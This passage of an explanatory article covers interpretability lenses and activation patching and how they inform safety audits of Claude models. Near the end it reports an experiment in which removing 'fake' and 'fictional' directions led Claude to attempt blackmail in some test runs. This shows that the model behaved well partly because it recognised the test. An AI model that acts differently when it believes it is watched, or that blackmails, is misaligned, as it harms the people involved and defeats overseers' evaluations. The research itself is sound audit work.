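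Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to fix this. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words and stop just before it. For a word w, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages to get μ_w and computed the direction

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot whatever the word. The template lens decoded "blackmail" directly. Swapping its Tchaikovsky direction with its Beethoven direction changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which swapping the first fragments of the names did not. But it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

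Even with longer names, a readout doesn't show how the concepts are related. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that eight is the number of legs, and one with "Anna", "Ben" and "father" could mean that either person is the other's father. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows the intermediates 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 shifts the answer towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 shifts it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The lens would show "63" in both cases, and only the effect on the answer shows which step uses it.

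"Seventeen" also appears among the decoded concepts in the same calculation, but it is apparently unused, since swapping the directions for 17 or 4 has essentially no effect on the answer. The first addition probably happens in directions that the lens doesn't decode.

### Boundaries depend on training and method

According to Curth and colleagues, family words become readable at a similar depth in models from the same family, but the depth differs between model families. The words become readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, although the architectures are much alike. When the team fine-tuned every weight of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the words became readable in much earlier layers, especially in the larger models, which also lost their general language ability. When the team instead used LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention weights,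 the depth hardly changed.

They also tested whether longer chains of relationships need more layers. With the logit lens, the LoRA-tuned models seemed to solve short and long chains at about the same depth. The team then used activation patching. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and copied a single hidden state from the original run into the changed one. Let D be the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. The recovery score is

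recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

A score of 1 means that the copied state fully restores the original preference. If copying the state at the changed word restores it, the information is still at that word, and if copying the state at the last token restores it, the information has reached that token. In longer stories, the information left the changed word at an earlier layer and finished reaching the last token at a later one. The models therefore used more layers for harder stories, which is the opposite of what the readouts alone suggested.

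Patching can also fail at a position that matters. In the fine-tuned models, copying a "brother" state into an "uncle" story worked much less well than the reverse. The models attended more to "uncle", so later tokens already contained information about it that copying a single state couldn't remove.

### Readouts and interventions in looped transformers

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) combined readouts with interventions in two small looped transformers, each of which applies the same three layers repeatedly. One task gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, as in finding the employer of Anna's mother. Training checks only the final answer.

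In one of the two designs, the logit lens finds each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produces it. When the team copied a newly computed entity to a later position, the model tended to apply the next relation to it there. After further passes through the loop, the lens still ranked the same entity first in 96.9% of cases, but the model could hardly use it, and a score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from a new state lowered it to 0.031. In both cases the lens identified the entity correctly but did not show whether the model could still use the state.

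The other design keeps the current entity at a fixed position, where the lens decoded it every time. When the team swapped the state there, the model applied its next relation to the new entity, which confirmed the readout. The states at the relation tokens control which relation comes next, though the lens rarely decoded the current entity from them. When the team replaced one of these states with the one from two passes after its use, the model skipped that relation and accuracy fell to 9.4%. Adding a fixed direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

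Sometimes both models gave correct answers without readable intermediate steps. In one task, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the divisor is 10 and the next multiplier is 5, then 3 and 7 both lead to 6. The result depends only on whether the current number is odd, so the model may never represent 3. Liang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts explain the missing steps. Readouts were usually more complete in tasks where every difference between intermediate values affects the answer. These models are tiny and each learned a single task, so the results show that readable steps can be missing, but not how often this happens in language models.

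### The case for lenses

Lenses take much less compute than most interventions, because one run of the model is enough to decode every state. A full patching experiment in Curth and colleagues' design needs a run for every combination of changed relationship, token and layer. For a story with 5 relationships and 60 tokens in a 32-layer model, that is 9,600 runs. So it makes sense to use a lens to choose where to intervene.

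The two methods also often agree in the middle layers. For the arithmetic example, Gurnee and colleagues patched Claude Opus 4.5 one layer at a time, adding the average difference between states with the true intermediate value and states with another value. Changing each of the three intermediate values affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown that value.

They also swapped the intermediate concept in 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate to compute the answer, and the swap probably doesn't work just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the answer "eight".

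The best evidence comes from concept directions that the team found without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply the same intermediate concept. They split each direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the relevant lens directions at their normal values. For this kind of question, then, much of the effect on the answer comes from directions that the lens decodes.

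### Evidence for a role, and where to look in an audit

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. For a claim such as "layers 20 to 24 retrieve the capital", that would mean:

- The layers' own updates, decoded with one fixed matrix, raise the scores of the right capitals.
- Removing this part of the updates harms the answer more than removing a random part of the same size, and swapping it gives the other country's capital.
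- The same intervention at other depths has a weaker or different effect.
- A measure that uses no lens gives similar boundaries, and the result holds for other prompts.

A claim about transformers in general also has to hold in other models. The patching results on Claude's arithmetic meet part of this standard. They show when later layers depend on the number 21, but not which layer computed it, because the team changed the accumulated state rather than a layer's update.

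Safety auditors often need to know whether a concept affects the model's behaviour, and less often which layer produced it. In the blackmail scenario, Claude's readouts included "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words between 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The share of runs in which Claude said the scenario was a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to Claude's good behaviour. Because Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions throughout this range, the result doesn't show which depth to monitor.

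The 38% to 92% range is a reasonable starting point for similar Claude models, but an auditor should check it on the model under test, using prompts with known intermediate concepts, and again after extensive fine-tuning.

It also helps to read several depths. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, about six of them appeared somewhere in the band after each word, but only one or two at any single layer. In a separate test, an automated auditor given Jacobian lens readouts only at 71% depth did about as well as one using a more compute-intensive method on four of six cases, and worse on the other two. In one of those two, it found no sign that Claude had taken a user for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. Readouts from other depths might have helped, although the reference answers came from the more compute-intensive method and may be wrong.

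Mentioning a concept in the prompt is often enough to put it in the readouts. "Fictional" might appear in a conversation about novels, for example. To check a suspicious word, an auditor can compare the readouts with those from ordinary conversations on the same subject, then remove the corresponding direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Finding nothing at any depth is only weak evidence of safety, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might leave as little trace in the readouts as Claude's line breaks did.
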